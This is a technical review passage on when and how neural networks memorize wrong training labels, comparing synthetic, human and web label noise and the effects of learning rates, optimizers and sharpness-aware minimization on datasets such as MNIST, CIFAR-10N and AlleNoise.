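Without the correction, memorization under 40% pair-flip noise seems to begin at epoch 1.8, ten epochs earlier than under uniform noise at the same rate. With the correction, it begins at epoch 6.9, five epochs earlier than under uniform noise. About half of the apparent ten-epoch gap therefore came from ordinary confusion between neighboring digits, which would have occurred whichever individual images had the wrong labels.

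Part of the remaining five epochs may arise because the score registers an effect only when the prediction changes. When two classes are nearly tied, even a weak influence from an image's own label can change the prediction. Baygorrea and Gomes also used an information-theoretic measure. When an image's true class is known, it gives the share of the uncertainty about the given label that the network's prediction removes. At 40% noise, this measure reached 10% at epoch 11.0 under pair-flip noise and 13.0 under uniform noise, and it barely changed with the pair-flip rate. Its scale depends on the noise, so the two epochs are not strictly comparable.

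The comparison tests the general rule directly because the network, images and noise rate are the same and only the choice of wrong labels differs. Memorization starts earlier under pair-flip noise on all three measures, by ten, five or two epochs depending on the measure. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size, and both findings come from one small network on one easy dataset.

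Pair-flip noise shortened the early-learning phase without removing it. At 40% noise, the corrected score reached 50% at epoch 17.4, compared with 20.2 under uniform noise. Test accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points between its best epoch and the last across the four pair-flip rates, so the networks still classified new digits much better before they memorized the wrong labels.

### Wrong labels based on a network's mistakes

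Pair-flip noise treats all 4s alike, whether they are clear or barely legible. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, argue that errors in real datasets depend on the individual image. They built a generator that gives wrong labels to the images that a network finds hardest to classify:

1. Train a network on the original labels for T epochs and record the probabilities that it gives each image at every epoch.
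2. Average these probabilities over all the epochs. For image i and class k, with $f_k^t$ the probability at epoch t, the average is

$$S_{i,k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_k^t(x_i).$$

3. For each image, find the wrong class with the highest average. That class is the image's candidate wrong label, and the average is its mislabeling score.
4. Rank the images by this score. For a noise rate of 20%, give the top 20% their candidate labels and leave the rest unchanged.

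A badly written 4, for example, might average 0.70 for "4" and 0.25 for "9", while a clear 4 averages 0.98 and 0.01. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.01, so the generator would relabel the badly written 4 as "9" long before it relabeled the clear one.

The last step is deterministic. Every image above the cutoff gets a wrong label, and the rest keep their correct ones. At a noise rate of 20%, the mislabeled images are therefore the most ambiguous ones, and even a perfect method for finding the clean examples would leave a training set without them.

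Chen and colleagues compared this instance-dependent noise with uniform noise at equal rates. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST for 50 epochs and a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. Training accuracy against the given labels was higher under the instance-dependent noise, while test accuracy peaked much lower and then fell less. On MNIST, test accuracy declined from very early in training. The critical sample ratio, which measures how many images lie close to a boundary between predicted classes, rose during training but stayed lower than under uniform noise.

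Chen and colleagues concluded that networks still learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, but that the effect is weaker. They also plotted the predictions for individual mislabeled images at 20% noise. In their examples, the probability of the true class often rose high and fluctuated before the network settled on the wrong label. The epoch at which it settled varied widely between images.

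The effect is probably weaker because the network can fit many of these wrong labels by learning a rule. If 4s with a nearly closed top usually carry the label "9", a network can learn to call such digits 9s without memorizing each image. It will then make the same mistake on new images, which lowers the test peak. Such a rule also needs fewer boundaries than singling out arbitrary images, which is consistent with the lower critical sample ratio.

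Much of the damage from instance-dependent noise is already present at the peak, so the smaller fall afterward does not mean that this noise does less damage. At the last epoch, test accuracy on MNIST was 85.6% with 20% instance-dependent noise and 65.8% with 40%. On CIFAR-10, it was 86.3% with 20% noise and 75.7% with 40%.

These results agree with the general rule but are a weak test of it, because Chen and colleagues compared training accuracy over all the examples, not M. The generator also chooses wrong labels to which a network of the same type gave a relatively high probability while learning from the original labels. A new network would probably make some of the same mistakes early in training even if it were trained without any wrong labels. Those mistakes raise accuracy against the given labels, so they look like early fitting of the wrong ones.

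The usual chance correction can't remove this effect because the correction is averaged over each class. A better baseline would come from a second network trained on the original labels. The share of generated wrong labels that this network predicted at each epoch would show how much of the apparent fitting occurs without training on those wrong labels.

The corrupted images are also harder than the clean ones, which works in the opposite direction, because networks tend to learn hard images late even when their labels are correct. With this generator, unlike with randomly assigned noise, a gap between the groups can therefore come from the images rather than the labels.

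### Rare images and repeated errors

How quickly a network fits a wrong label may also depend on how many similar images have the right one. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analyzed this in a mathematical model where an input appears l times in the training data, each time with a separately drawn label. The l copies can represent similar but not identical images. A network that memorizes their labels predicts each label as often as it appears among them, so if three of ten similar cats are labeled "dog", it predicts "dog" for such cats 30% of the time.

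In this model, memorizing wrong labels harms accuracy on new data more when the input is common than when it is rare. The lower bound on the harm grows with $l^2/n^2$ multiplied by the noise rate for that input. But errors on common inputs are easier to correct, because a majority vote can draw on more labels. With two classes and a 30% chance that each label is wrong, a single label is right 70% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority of 51 more than 99%.

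The same majority of correct labels helps produce the early-learning phase. Liu notes that noise rates may be higher for rare inputs, which are harder to recognize and label. Such noise would leave fewer correctly labeled neighbors to counteract each error, so networks might fit the wrong labels sooner. Chen and colleagues' generator may have a similar effect by mislabeling all of the most ambiguous images. Their results could therefore reflect errors concentrated among similar images as well as a predictable choice of wrong class.

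Liu trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, once with label noise that was independent of the image and once with label noise based on randomly weighted pixels. Plots of the losses at several stages showed that, under both kinds of noise, the losses for correctly and wrongly labeled images overlapped and the network memorized labels from both groups. The experiment did not measure when the network fitted the wrong labels, so it does not settle whether the network fitted the correct ones first.

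*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) examined other noise generators, one based on a large language model and one on a classifier's confidence. The data were graphs, in which links connect the examples. The researchers generated each kind of noise ten times and counted how often each example was mislabeled. Class-conditional noise spread the errors evenly within each class, whereas the language-model noise repeatedly affected the same examples. Under instance-dependent noise, classifiers were also less certain about the examples mislabeled most often.

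This correlation was strongest for the confidence-based noise, as expected, since its generator uses a classifier's probabilities to choose the errors. The findings confirm that these generators concentrate errors on ambiguous examples. They are consistent with the idea that such errors are easier to predict from the input, but they don't show whether networks fit these errors earlier.

### Training sets with only wrong labels

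Even when every label is wrong, the labels can carry information about the true classes. Baygorrea and Gomes used three methods to replace all the MNIST training labels: drawing each new label from the nine wrong digits, drawing it from all ten digits, or shuffling the original labels among the images. With the last two methods, the labels are independent of the images, and about a tenth are correct by chance.

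Shuffled labels and labels drawn from all ten digits both led to a final test accuracy of 10.1%, about what guessing would give. Labels drawn only from the wrong digits led to 0.5%. An image of a 3 never carried the label "3", so the network learned to predict other digits for it. The network had to recognize 3s to avoid the right answer so consistently on new images. On Fashion-MNIST, the same procedure gave a test accuracy of 1.6%.

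Ruling out one of ten equally likely classes supplies only a little of the information needed to identify the true one:

$$\frac{\ln(10/9)}{\ln 10} \approx 4.6\%.$$

The network's test predictions carried 4.0%, compared with 0.2% after training on either kind of independent label.

The network also fitted the informative labels faster. After 200 epochs, it had memorized 96% of the labels drawn from the wrong digits, 88% of the shuffled labels and 86% of those drawn from all ten digits. The corrected score reached 50% at epochs 23.1, 35.1 and 39.2 respectively. The result supports the general rule, since the network fitted labels sooner when the images partly predicted them. But the experiment had no separate group of clean examples, so it shows how fast the network fitted wrong labels but not how much later it fitted them than correct ones.

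The value of q alone does not explain these differences. The corrected score reached 10% at epoch 9.6 with labels drawn from the nine wrong digits (q = 0.11), at epoch 13.5 with labels drawn from all ten digits (q = 0.10), and at epoch 9.7 under 10% pair-flip noise (q = 0.10). One possible explanation is that informative labels teach the network features of the digits, which then help it tell individual images apart, but Baygorrea and Gomes did not test this.

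Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, had already pointed out that when labels are always wrong, features that help to recognize the other classes also help to predict the label, so memorization is not the only way to fit the data. They therefore allowed their random labels to match the true class by chance. They argued for this effect without measuring it, and the MNIST runs provide a measurement. The effect should be smaller with more classes. With 100 classes, as in their CIFAR-100 experiments, ruling out one class supplies only about 0.2% of the information needed to determine the label.

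Stephenson and colleagues also explain why labels unrelated to the input have little effect at the start of training. They split the gradient into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. For the last-layer weight that connects unit β to class α, the label-dependent part is

$$-\left\langle \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \alpha]\,\left(\phi_\beta(x_i) - \bar{\phi}_\beta\right)\right\rangle,$$

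where $\phi_\beta(x_i)$ is the unit's activation for image i, $\bar{\phi}_\beta$ is its average over the training set, and the angle brackets denote an average over all examples. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \alpha]$ is 1 if the given label is α and 0 otherwise.

If someone assigns the label "truck" at random, the images that receive it are a random sample, so their average activation is close to the overall average and they produce a gradient close to zero. Real trucks share features, so their activations differ consistently from the average and produce a sizeable gradient. Stephenson and colleagues found this difference early in the training of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100.

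By the same reasoning, wrong labels that follow visible features of the images should influence the weights from the start of training. That would explain why networks fit them sooner than random ones, but Stephenson and colleagues studied only randomly assigned labels.

Modular addition is an exception. In Liu and Lu's runs, the network fitted the wrong labels first, even though they were almost impossible to predict from the input. So networks probably fit unpredictable wrong labels late only when they can learn to predict the correct labels early in training.

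## Label errors made by people and found on the web

The label errors in most real datasets are accidental. A worker misreads a blurred photograph, or a web search for "ladybug" returns a picture of a fly. Such errors often depend on something visible in the input, so a network can learn many of them as general patterns, without memorizing them one by one. Networks trained on human labels for CIFAR-10 still seem to go through an early-learning phase, but there is little sign of one in a large set of online product listings. The evidence in both cases is indirect, because few researchers have measured M and R for natural errors.

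### The Clothing1M argument

Clothing1M contains about a million photographs of clothes from shopping websites, in 14 classes. The labels come from the text around each photograph, and an estimated 38% are wrong. Chen and colleagues, whose noise generator mislabels the most ambiguous images, also tested whether the errors in Clothing1M could be class-conditional. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Train a network on some of the images and hold out the rest. The network never sees the held-out labels. If the noise is class-conditional, its prediction for a held-out image of true class i is therefore independent of the label that the image happened to get.
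2. The chance that the two match is then an average of the entries in row i of the transition matrix, weighted by how often the network predicts each class. An average cannot exceed the largest entry, $\max_j T_{ij}$.
3. Let $w_i$ be the share of images in class i. Whatever the network has learned, its expected error against the given labels on held-out images is at least

$$1 - \sum_i w_i \max_j T_{ij}.$$

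4. With a transition matrix and class shares estimated from images whose labels people had corrected, this bound is 0.3817.
5. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 500,000 images and measured an error of 0.1605 on the rest. (They call this figure an accuracy at one point, but the calculation uses it as an error.)

They put the probability of such a low error under class-conditional noise below $10^{-21250}$. They treated the estimated matrix as exact, so the number means little in itself, but estimation error could hardly explain a gap of 22 percentage points. This does not show what the network had learned. If a shop posts several photographs of one product under the same text, the network could match a wrong held-out label by memorizing the label of a near-copy in the training set.

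The network's predictions matched 84% of the held-out labels. Only 62% of those labels were correct, so at least 22% were wrong labels that the network predicted. This is at least 22/38, or about 58%, of the wrong labels, on images the network had never seen. On data like these, a network can have a high M on the training set without having memorized anything.

### Human labels for CIFAR-10

Clothing1M lacks verified labels for most of its images, so researchers cannot track its clean and corrupted examples separately. Wei and colleagues created CIFAR-10N, a dataset that allows this, by paying 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labeled each image, and the original labels serve as the true classes. CIFAR-10N has five sets of labels. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote, the three "Random" sets each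 use one worker's label per image, and "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one.

The workers' errors depended on the images. Workers confused trucks and automobiles most often, at rates of roughly 25% to 30%. To test whether errors depended on the individual image, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters, using features from a trained network, and compared the workers' errors across clusters. Under class-conditional noise, the clusters should differ only by chance, but they differed far more than that in every class except automobiles. The reported p-value of about $10^{-36}$ is too small, because the test treats ten repetitions of the clustering on the same labels as separate data, but the conclusion that errors depend on the image is plausible.

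Some of the errors had little to do with the images. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches, but the noise rate in the Worst set ranged from 30% in one batch to 59% in another. Since the batches were equally difficult on average, the variation must have come from the workers. Wei and colleagues suspect that some of them submitted careless answers. A network could therefore predict only some human label errors from the images.

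To compare human errors with artificial noise, Wei and colleagues generated class-conditional labels with the same transition matrix as each human set. Both versions contain the same proportion of trucks labeled "automobile", but only the human errors depend on the particular image. They trained a ResNet-34 with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

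| Label set | Noise rate | Human errors | Synthetic errors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 9.03% | 87.77 | 92.12 | 4.35 |
| Random 1 | 17.23% | 85.02 | 91.03 | 6.01 |
| Random 2 | 18.12% | 86.46 | 90.96 | 4.50 |
| Random 3 | 17.64% | 85.16 | 90.98 | 5.82 |
| Worst | 40.21% | 77.69 | 86.69 | 9.00 |

With the original labels, the network reached 92.92% accuracy. Synthetic errors at a rate of 9% lowered this by less than one point, while human errors at the same rate lowered it by five. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with 40.20% human errors, the gap between the two kinds of error was only 1.20 points, perhaps because the human errors there depend less on the individual image. The cluster test found a significant difference in only about half of the 100 classes, but each class has a tenth as many images as in CIFAR-10, which makes a difference harder to detect.

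Wei and colleagues also plotted how the ResNet-34 came to fit the labels, and concluded that it memorizes more easily under human noise. They count an image as memorized when the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. This differs from M, since a truck labeled "automobile" counts as memorized if the network is 96% sure it is a truck, even though the image counts towards R. Their plots separate confident correct predictions from confident wrong ones, but the paper gives no figures for when either kind appears. The result supports the view that human errors are easier to fit than synthetic ones, but it doesn't establish that the network fits them as early as the correct labels.

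Better evidence on the order comes from early-learning regularization, a training method that relies on the network fitting correct labels first. Liu and colleagues proposed it together with their measurements of M and R. It adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. This should help if the early predictions are more accurate than the labels, but it would reinforce the workers' errors if the network fitted them from the start. In Wei and colleagues' runs, the method raised test accuracy from 85.02% to 91.46% on Random 1 and from 77.69% to 83.58% on Worst, but only from 92.92% to 93.45% with the original labels. So the network probably predicted the true class for many mislabeled images before it fitted the workers' errors.

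Bathula and Joshi's gradient measurements on CIFAR-10N support the same conclusion. Nearly all the examples that raised the effective rank most were mislabeled, which we would expect if the network had to fit each of those human errors individually.

### Human errors that need no memorization

The influence-based score compares networks trained with and without an example, and can identify which human errors a network learns from other images. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) estimated this score in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* for the wrong labels in Random 1 and an equal number of correct ones. They trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, each without a random 30% of these examples, and repeated the procedure with synthetic errors that had the same transition matrix.

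They expected human errors to have the lower scores, since networks should be able to learn them as patterns. Instead, a larger share of the synthetic errors had low scores. Taken alone, this result would suggest that networks memorize human errors more than random ones.

A low score can have two opposite causes. If networks predict a given wrong label 90% of the time when they have trained on it and 85% of the time when they haven't, the score is the difference, 0.05. It is low because the networks already learn the same error from other images. The score is also 0.05 if the two figures are 10% and 5%, but in that case the networks rarely fit the label even when they have trained on it.

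Lim and colleagues plotted the two probabilities separately. Synthetic errors were sparse in the region where both probabilities are high, and human errors were denser there. Many synthetic errors had low scores because the networks never learned them. The direction of the difference is clear from the plots, but the researchers give no percentages to show how large it is.

They then looked at the human errors for which both probabilities exceeded 0.6. In the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs, some of these images formed tight groups inside their true class. The wrong label was usually that of the nearest other class. One group consisted of deer labeled "horse".

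The score describes trained networks, so it does not show when they fit a label. But a network that can predict an image's wrong label without training on that example does not need to memorize the label, and could fit it while still learning general patterns. A likely case is a group of similar deer images that workers labeled as horses. For these images there may be no early-learning phase, even if the average over all human errors shows one.

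### Web images at controlled noise rates

Errors on the web also differ from workers' errors in that the image often belongs to none of the classes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built training sets with known rates of such errors. They started with two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. They searched Google for the class names and for images similar to those in the datasets, and three to five annotators then judged whether each label was correct. For a noise rate of 40%, the researchers replaced 40% of the original images with wrongly labeled web images. For comparison, they made versions with uniform noise at the same rates, from 0 to 80%.

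The experiments used Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network, trained both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the highest and final test accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training at 40% noise.

| Dataset and starting point | Uniform: peak | Uniform: final | Web: peak | Web: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, pre-trained | 81.6 | 61.0 | 80.7 | 74.0 |
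| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9 | 43.5 | 64.5 | 54.7 |
| Stanford Cars, pre-trained | 69.3 | 56.8 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4 | 37.2 | 77.4 | 76.9 |

Accuracy fell less after its peak under web noise in all four settings, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues read a large fall as a sign that the network had learned general patterns before it memorized the wrong labels. They concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" on web noise, at least when the classes are as similar as car models are. The fall was also smaller when they built the training sets from web images alone, so mixing two sources of images does not explain it.

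However, the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network fits correct labels first, because it depends on how much harm the wrong labels do as well as on when the network fits them. Memorizing that a particular fly is a "ladybug" does little damage if the test set contains no flies, so a network could fit such labels late and still keep its accuracy. In the runs on Stanford Cars from scratch, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 20% *uniform* noise, from 69.9% to 69.0%. If a small fall meant that a network had not learned patterns first, one would have to conclude that this network did not do so under uniform noise either.

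The early-learning phase may still be shorter with web noise. When a truck is labeled "automobile", correctly labeled trucks counteract its gradient. No correctly labeled flies counteract the gradient of a fly labeled "ladybug", because the dataset has no fly class, and the images the fly most resembles may be ladybugs.

Jiang and colleagues' annotations would allow a direct test because they record which images have wrong labels. A researcher could measure M on those images after every epoch and compare it with how often the network's predictions match the wrong labels of similar held-out images. R would be undefined for the fly because none of the 100 classes is correct for it.

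### Product titles in the wrong category

Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024), in *AlleNoise*, did measure agreement on held-out examples. Their dataset contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish marketplace Allegro. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category, and the correct one is known from customers' complaints or from corrections by Allegro's experts. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on many languages, for ten epochs on the real errors and on four kinds of synthetic errors at the same rate.

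They tracked how often the network's prediction matched the wrong label on mislabeled products in a validation set.

| Errors | Agreement with wrong labels, held-out products | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | close to 0 | 71.97% |
| Pair-flip | close to 0 | 71.92% |
| Swaps between neighboring categories | 2–8% | 71.77% |
| Swaps between categories a classifier confuses | 2–8% | 70.75% |
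| Real | up to 70% | 63.71% |

The agreement figures cover several training methods, and the accuracies are for ordinary cross-entropy. With correct labels, accuracy was 74.85%.

Rączkowska and colleagues call this agreement memorization, though they note that other researchers measure memorization on the training set. The network had never trained on these products, so it could not have memorized their labels. The 70% agreement shows that most of the real errors were learnable. The network picked up a rule from mislabeled training products and applied it to new ones. If M on the training set were 0.90, for example, only the 0.20 difference would reflect training on those particular labels.

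Confusable categories alone do not produce this effect. The last synthetic version moved products only between categories that a trained classifier tends to confuse, yet agreement stayed below 10%. When 15% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct category is still the most common label for every kind of product, so a network that learns the most common label is right. Sellers' mistakes are much more concentrated, and in many specialized categories more than half of the labels are wrong. For example, sellers often list safety shoes under derby shoes or ankle boots instead of in their own category, so a network that learns the most common label for a safety shoe learns the wrong one.

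The training curves fit this explanation. Accuracy on the given labels rose almost as it did with correct labels, and more readily than with any synthetic noise. Early-learning regularization, which had helped a lot on CIFAR-10N, left test accuracy unchanged at 63.72%, though it raised accuracy from 71.92% to 73.21% on the same titles with pair-flip noise. The network's early predictions on the real data were apparently no better than the given labels, at least for the mislabeled titles.

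The way Rączkowska and colleagues collected the data may exaggerate the contrast. They took the mislabeled products from complaints and clean-ups, and the correctly labeled ones from the most popular listings. If experts moved whole groups of similar products at once, the errors in the dataset would be more alike, and so easier to learn, than errors across the marketplace. Machine translation of the titles into English is a lesser concern, since the real errors lowered accuracy by about 11 points in either language.

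### When the true label is uncertain

When label errors occur naturally, someone has to decide afterwards which labels are wrong. In AlleNoise, the researchers assumed that popular products were in the right category. In Jiang and colleagues' study, annotators disagreed with one another on 11% of the web images.

The published totals for CIFAR-10N show roughly how many cases are doubtful. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, but all three gave the original label on only 59.79%, the share with no wrong label in the Worst set. On the other 0.48%, about 240 images, the workers agreed on a different class. Either nearly everyone misidentifies these images, or the original label is wrong. They make up about 5% of the supposed errors in the Aggregate set. A network that predicts the workers' label for them would add to M, even if it had recognized the object correctly. Some of the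 errors that Lim and colleagues' networks predicted without training on them may be of this kind. Lim and colleagues remark that several of the "deer" look like moose.

Other images fit two classes. CIFAR-100 includes photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The original label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". Both labels are correct, yet a prediction of "man" early in training counts toward M as fitting a wrong label, and a prediction of "flatfish" counts toward R as resisting one.

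## Learning rate, regularization and data augmentation

A network may memorize nearly all the wrong labels in a dataset or hardly any of them, depending on the settings of the training run. To study one setting, researchers change it and keep the images and labels the same. A change that seems to help can have any of three effects:

- It can delay memorization, so that M rises later but reaches the same level.
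- It can prevent memorization within the run, so that M is still low at the last epoch.
- It can raise the early peak, so that the network's best test accuracy is higher, whatever happens to M afterwards.

Test accuracy alone often can't separate these effects. Suppose M normally reaches 90% at epoch 50 and a new setting delays this until epoch 150. A researcher who stops at epoch 100 would conclude that the setting prevents memorization, but by epoch 200 it would seem to have done nothing. A higher peak in test accuracy is also ambiguous, because many of these settings improve accuracy even when every label is correct.

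### High and low learning rates

Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with uniform label noise, using ordinary cross-entropy and a constant learning rate for 120 epochs. At a rate of 0.02, test accuracy was high early and then gradually declined as the network fitted the wrong labels, but at 0.2 it stayed high to the end.

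In a longer run of 600 epochs, they started with a learning rate of 0.2 and divided it by 10 after epochs 200 and 400. During the first stage, the training loss was clearly higher when more labels were wrong, as one would expect if the network was not fitting the wrong ones. By the end, the loss was close to zero even when they had replaced 90% of the labels. The high rate therefore delayed memorization, but the network could still memorize the labels once the rate dropped.

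The table gives their results, in percent, for 120 epochs of training with a learning rate that starts at 0.2 and drops by a factor of 10 after epochs 40 and 80. Replacement labels could match the true class, so the second column gives the expected share of wrong labels. The last two columns show how often the network predicted the true class on all training images, including those with corrupted labels.

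| Labels replaced | Labels wrong | Test accuracy, best | Test accuracy, final | True class on training images, best | True class on training images, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| 30 | 27 | 88.4 | 72.2 | 92.7 | 74.6 |
| 50 | 45 | 85.0 | 55.3 | 88.2 | 57.6 |
| 70 | 63 | 78.4 | 36.6 | 80.1 | 39.6 |
| 90 | 81 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 41.4 | 21.7 |

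Tanaka and colleagues don't list M or R, but the table puts limits on R. Accuracy against the true classes combines the two groups:

$$A_{\text{true}} = (1 - r)\,A_{\text{clean}} + r R.$$

With 45% of the labels wrong, the best figure was 88.2%. Even if the network classified every clean example correctly, R must have been at least 0.74, from (0.882 − 0.55)/0.45. At the end of training, R was about 0.06 if the network had fitted all the clean labels. At every noise rate, the final figure is within three points of the share of correct labels, the figure that full memorization would produce.

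Test accuracy started to fall around epoch 40, when the learning rate first dropped. The run at a constant rate of 0.2 lasted just as long without a similar decline, so training time alone doesn't explain the fall. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* also reports a sharp rise in M after a rate cut, which fits the idea that lowering the rate contributed to the fall.

The pattern was similar when Tanaka and colleagues mislabeled images as similar classes, such as trucks as automobiles. They mislabeled 40% of the images in five of the ten classes, so 20% of all labels were wrong. Test accuracy peaked at 87.1% and ended at 75.7%. At the end of training, the network predicted the true class for 80.2% of the training images, almost exactly the share with correct labels.

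### What a large learning rate holds back

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, offer a possible explanation, although their experiments contain no wrong labels. They analyzed data with two kinds of pattern. One kind is simple enough for a linear classifier but noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn it well. The other consists of a few nearly identical inputs with different labels, which a network can memorize from few examples, but only by making fine distinctions.

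"Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks" proves that a two-layer network with a small learning rate quickly learns fine distinctions in the data, and then learns little about a simpler pattern from examples that contain both. With a large rate and noisy updates, the network learns only the simple pattern until the rate drops. The noise keeps changing how the hidden units respond to an input, which stops the network from settling on the fine distinctions.

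Li and colleagues tested this on images by adding a small patch that indicated the class to some CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% contained only the patch, and 64% had both. A Wide ResNet with a small learning rate learned the patch very quickly. With a large rate, it learned the patch only after the rate dropped at epoch 30. Li and colleagues also trained a network at the small rate with random noise added before every activation layer, and reduced the noise at epoch 30. This network also learned the patch only after epoch 30, so noise can delay learning even when the steps are small.

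At the small learning rate, relying on the patch reduced accuracy on images without a patch to 70%, compared with about 83% after training on the ordinary dataset.

Fitting a wrong label also requires a fine distinction, because the network must separate one mislabeled truck from many similar trucks. But the patch appeared in 80% of the training images, whereas each random wrong label affects only one. The experiment shows that the learning rate can change which information a network learns first, but it applies to wrong labels only by analogy. Tanaka and colleagues' results agree with that analogy.

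The same experiments show why people don't keep the learning rate high throughout training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the network with the large initial rate overtook the one with the small rate only after they lowered the large rate. When the training set contains wrong labels, lowering the rate, which normally improves accuracy, also lets the network memorize those labels.

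### Optimizers and schedules on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes varied the optimizer and schedule in their small MNIST network. One variant replaced Adam with SGD (ordinary mini-batch gradient descent) with momentum and a constant learning rate of 0.01. Another lowered Adam's learning rate along a cosine curve. A third added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. The table averages over uniform noise rates from 20% to 80%, with ten runs per rate.

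| Training method | Runs reaching interpolation | Fall in test accuracy from best to final epoch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, constant rate | 0% | 40.3 |
| Adam, cosine schedule | 75% | 38.3 |
| Adam, weight decay | 3% | 39.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 100% | 39.8 |

With SGD, the median run reached interpolation at epoch 18 when all the labels were correct and between epochs 113 and 122 when some were wrong. With the cosine schedule, the runs at noise rates up to 60% reached interpolation, but none did with Adam at a constant rate. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, since smaller steps late in training helped the network fit the remaining wrong labels.

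Yet the fall in test accuracy differed by only two points between the methods. Under Adam at a constant rate, M already ended between 96% and 98%, so fitting the last few wrong labels could do little further harm. Interpolation is therefore a poor measure of how much memorization has harmed test accuracy. These runs also show that a constant learning rate does not prevent memorization unless it is high enough to stop the network from making the fine distinctions that memorization requires.

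Doubling the length of the Adam runs to 400 epochs barely raised M at 80% noise. It had little more effect when every label was wrong, where M rose from 0.962 to 0.978 and still no run reached interpolation. Memorization had nearly leveled off by epoch 200.

Weight decay of 10⁻⁴ had little effect. Tanaka and colleagues used the same value in their CIFAR-10 runs, and their network memorized nearly all the training labels once the learning rate fell. Neither experiment shows what much stronger weight decay would do.

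### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes the point at which the optimizer computes the gradient. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied a version that treats each example in a mini-batch separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss and shift the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises this loss.
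2. Compute the example's gradient again at the shifted weights.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the average of the new gradients.

For a batch of n examples with losses $L_i$ and a learning rate η, the update is

$$\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_i(w)}{\lVert \nabla L_i(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \nabla L_i(w + \epsilon_i).$$

SAM was designed to find flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. But under label noise, the best test accuracy comes long before the loss converges, so the flatness of the final solution can't explain that accuracy. Baek and colleagues instead studied what SAM does early in training.

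They first analyzed a linear classifier with two classes. Let z be its score in favor of the given label, so that z is large and positive for an example that it fits well. SAM multiplies the length of that example's gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma(-z + C)}{\sigma(-z)}, \qquad C = \rho\,\lVert x \rVert, \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

With C = 1, the factor is about 2.5 for a well-fitted example with z = 3 and 1.03 for a badly fitted one with z = −3. Early in training, the well-fitted examples are mostly clean, so SAM slows the shrinking of clean gradients that normally lets gradients from wrong labels dominate the updates.

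Deep networks behaved differently. Baek and colleagues shifted the weights when computing only one of the gradient's two factors at a time. One factor is the prediction error, and the other, the output factor, describes how the network's output changes with the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform label noise for 200 epochs, at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and without random changes to the images.

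| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM, shift in the prediction error only | 54.1% |
| SAM, shift in the output factor only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8% |

Almost all of the gain came from the output factor, so the reweighting that helps the linear classifier explains little here. For a network of two linear layers, Baek and colleagues showed that shifting this factor acts approximately as a penalty on the hidden activations and the last layer's weights. SAM also shrank both in ResNet-18. Adding such penalties directly to SGD recovered about half the gain.

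They suggest that the penalties help by keeping the network's outputs small, which prevents it from becoming extremely confident. Even correctly classified clean examples then keep some loss and continue to counteract the wrong labels. Consistent with this, the loss on clean examples was much higher under SAM than under SGD at the same gap between clean and noisy training accuracy.

The closest evidence on M comes from measuring accuracy separately on the clean and corrupted training examples. By the time accuracy on the corrupted examples rose above chance, a network trained with SAM had fitted more of the clean ones than one trained without it. SAM therefore raised the early peak by increasing how much the network learned from clean examples before memorization began. The comparison of peaks does not show that SAM prevented memorization later.

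Part of SAM's gain was unrelated to wrong labels, since it raised accuracy by 17 points with 30% noise but still by 8 points with none. The simpler penalties raised accuracy by 8 points with noise and 1 point without, so their benefit was more specific to wrong labels.

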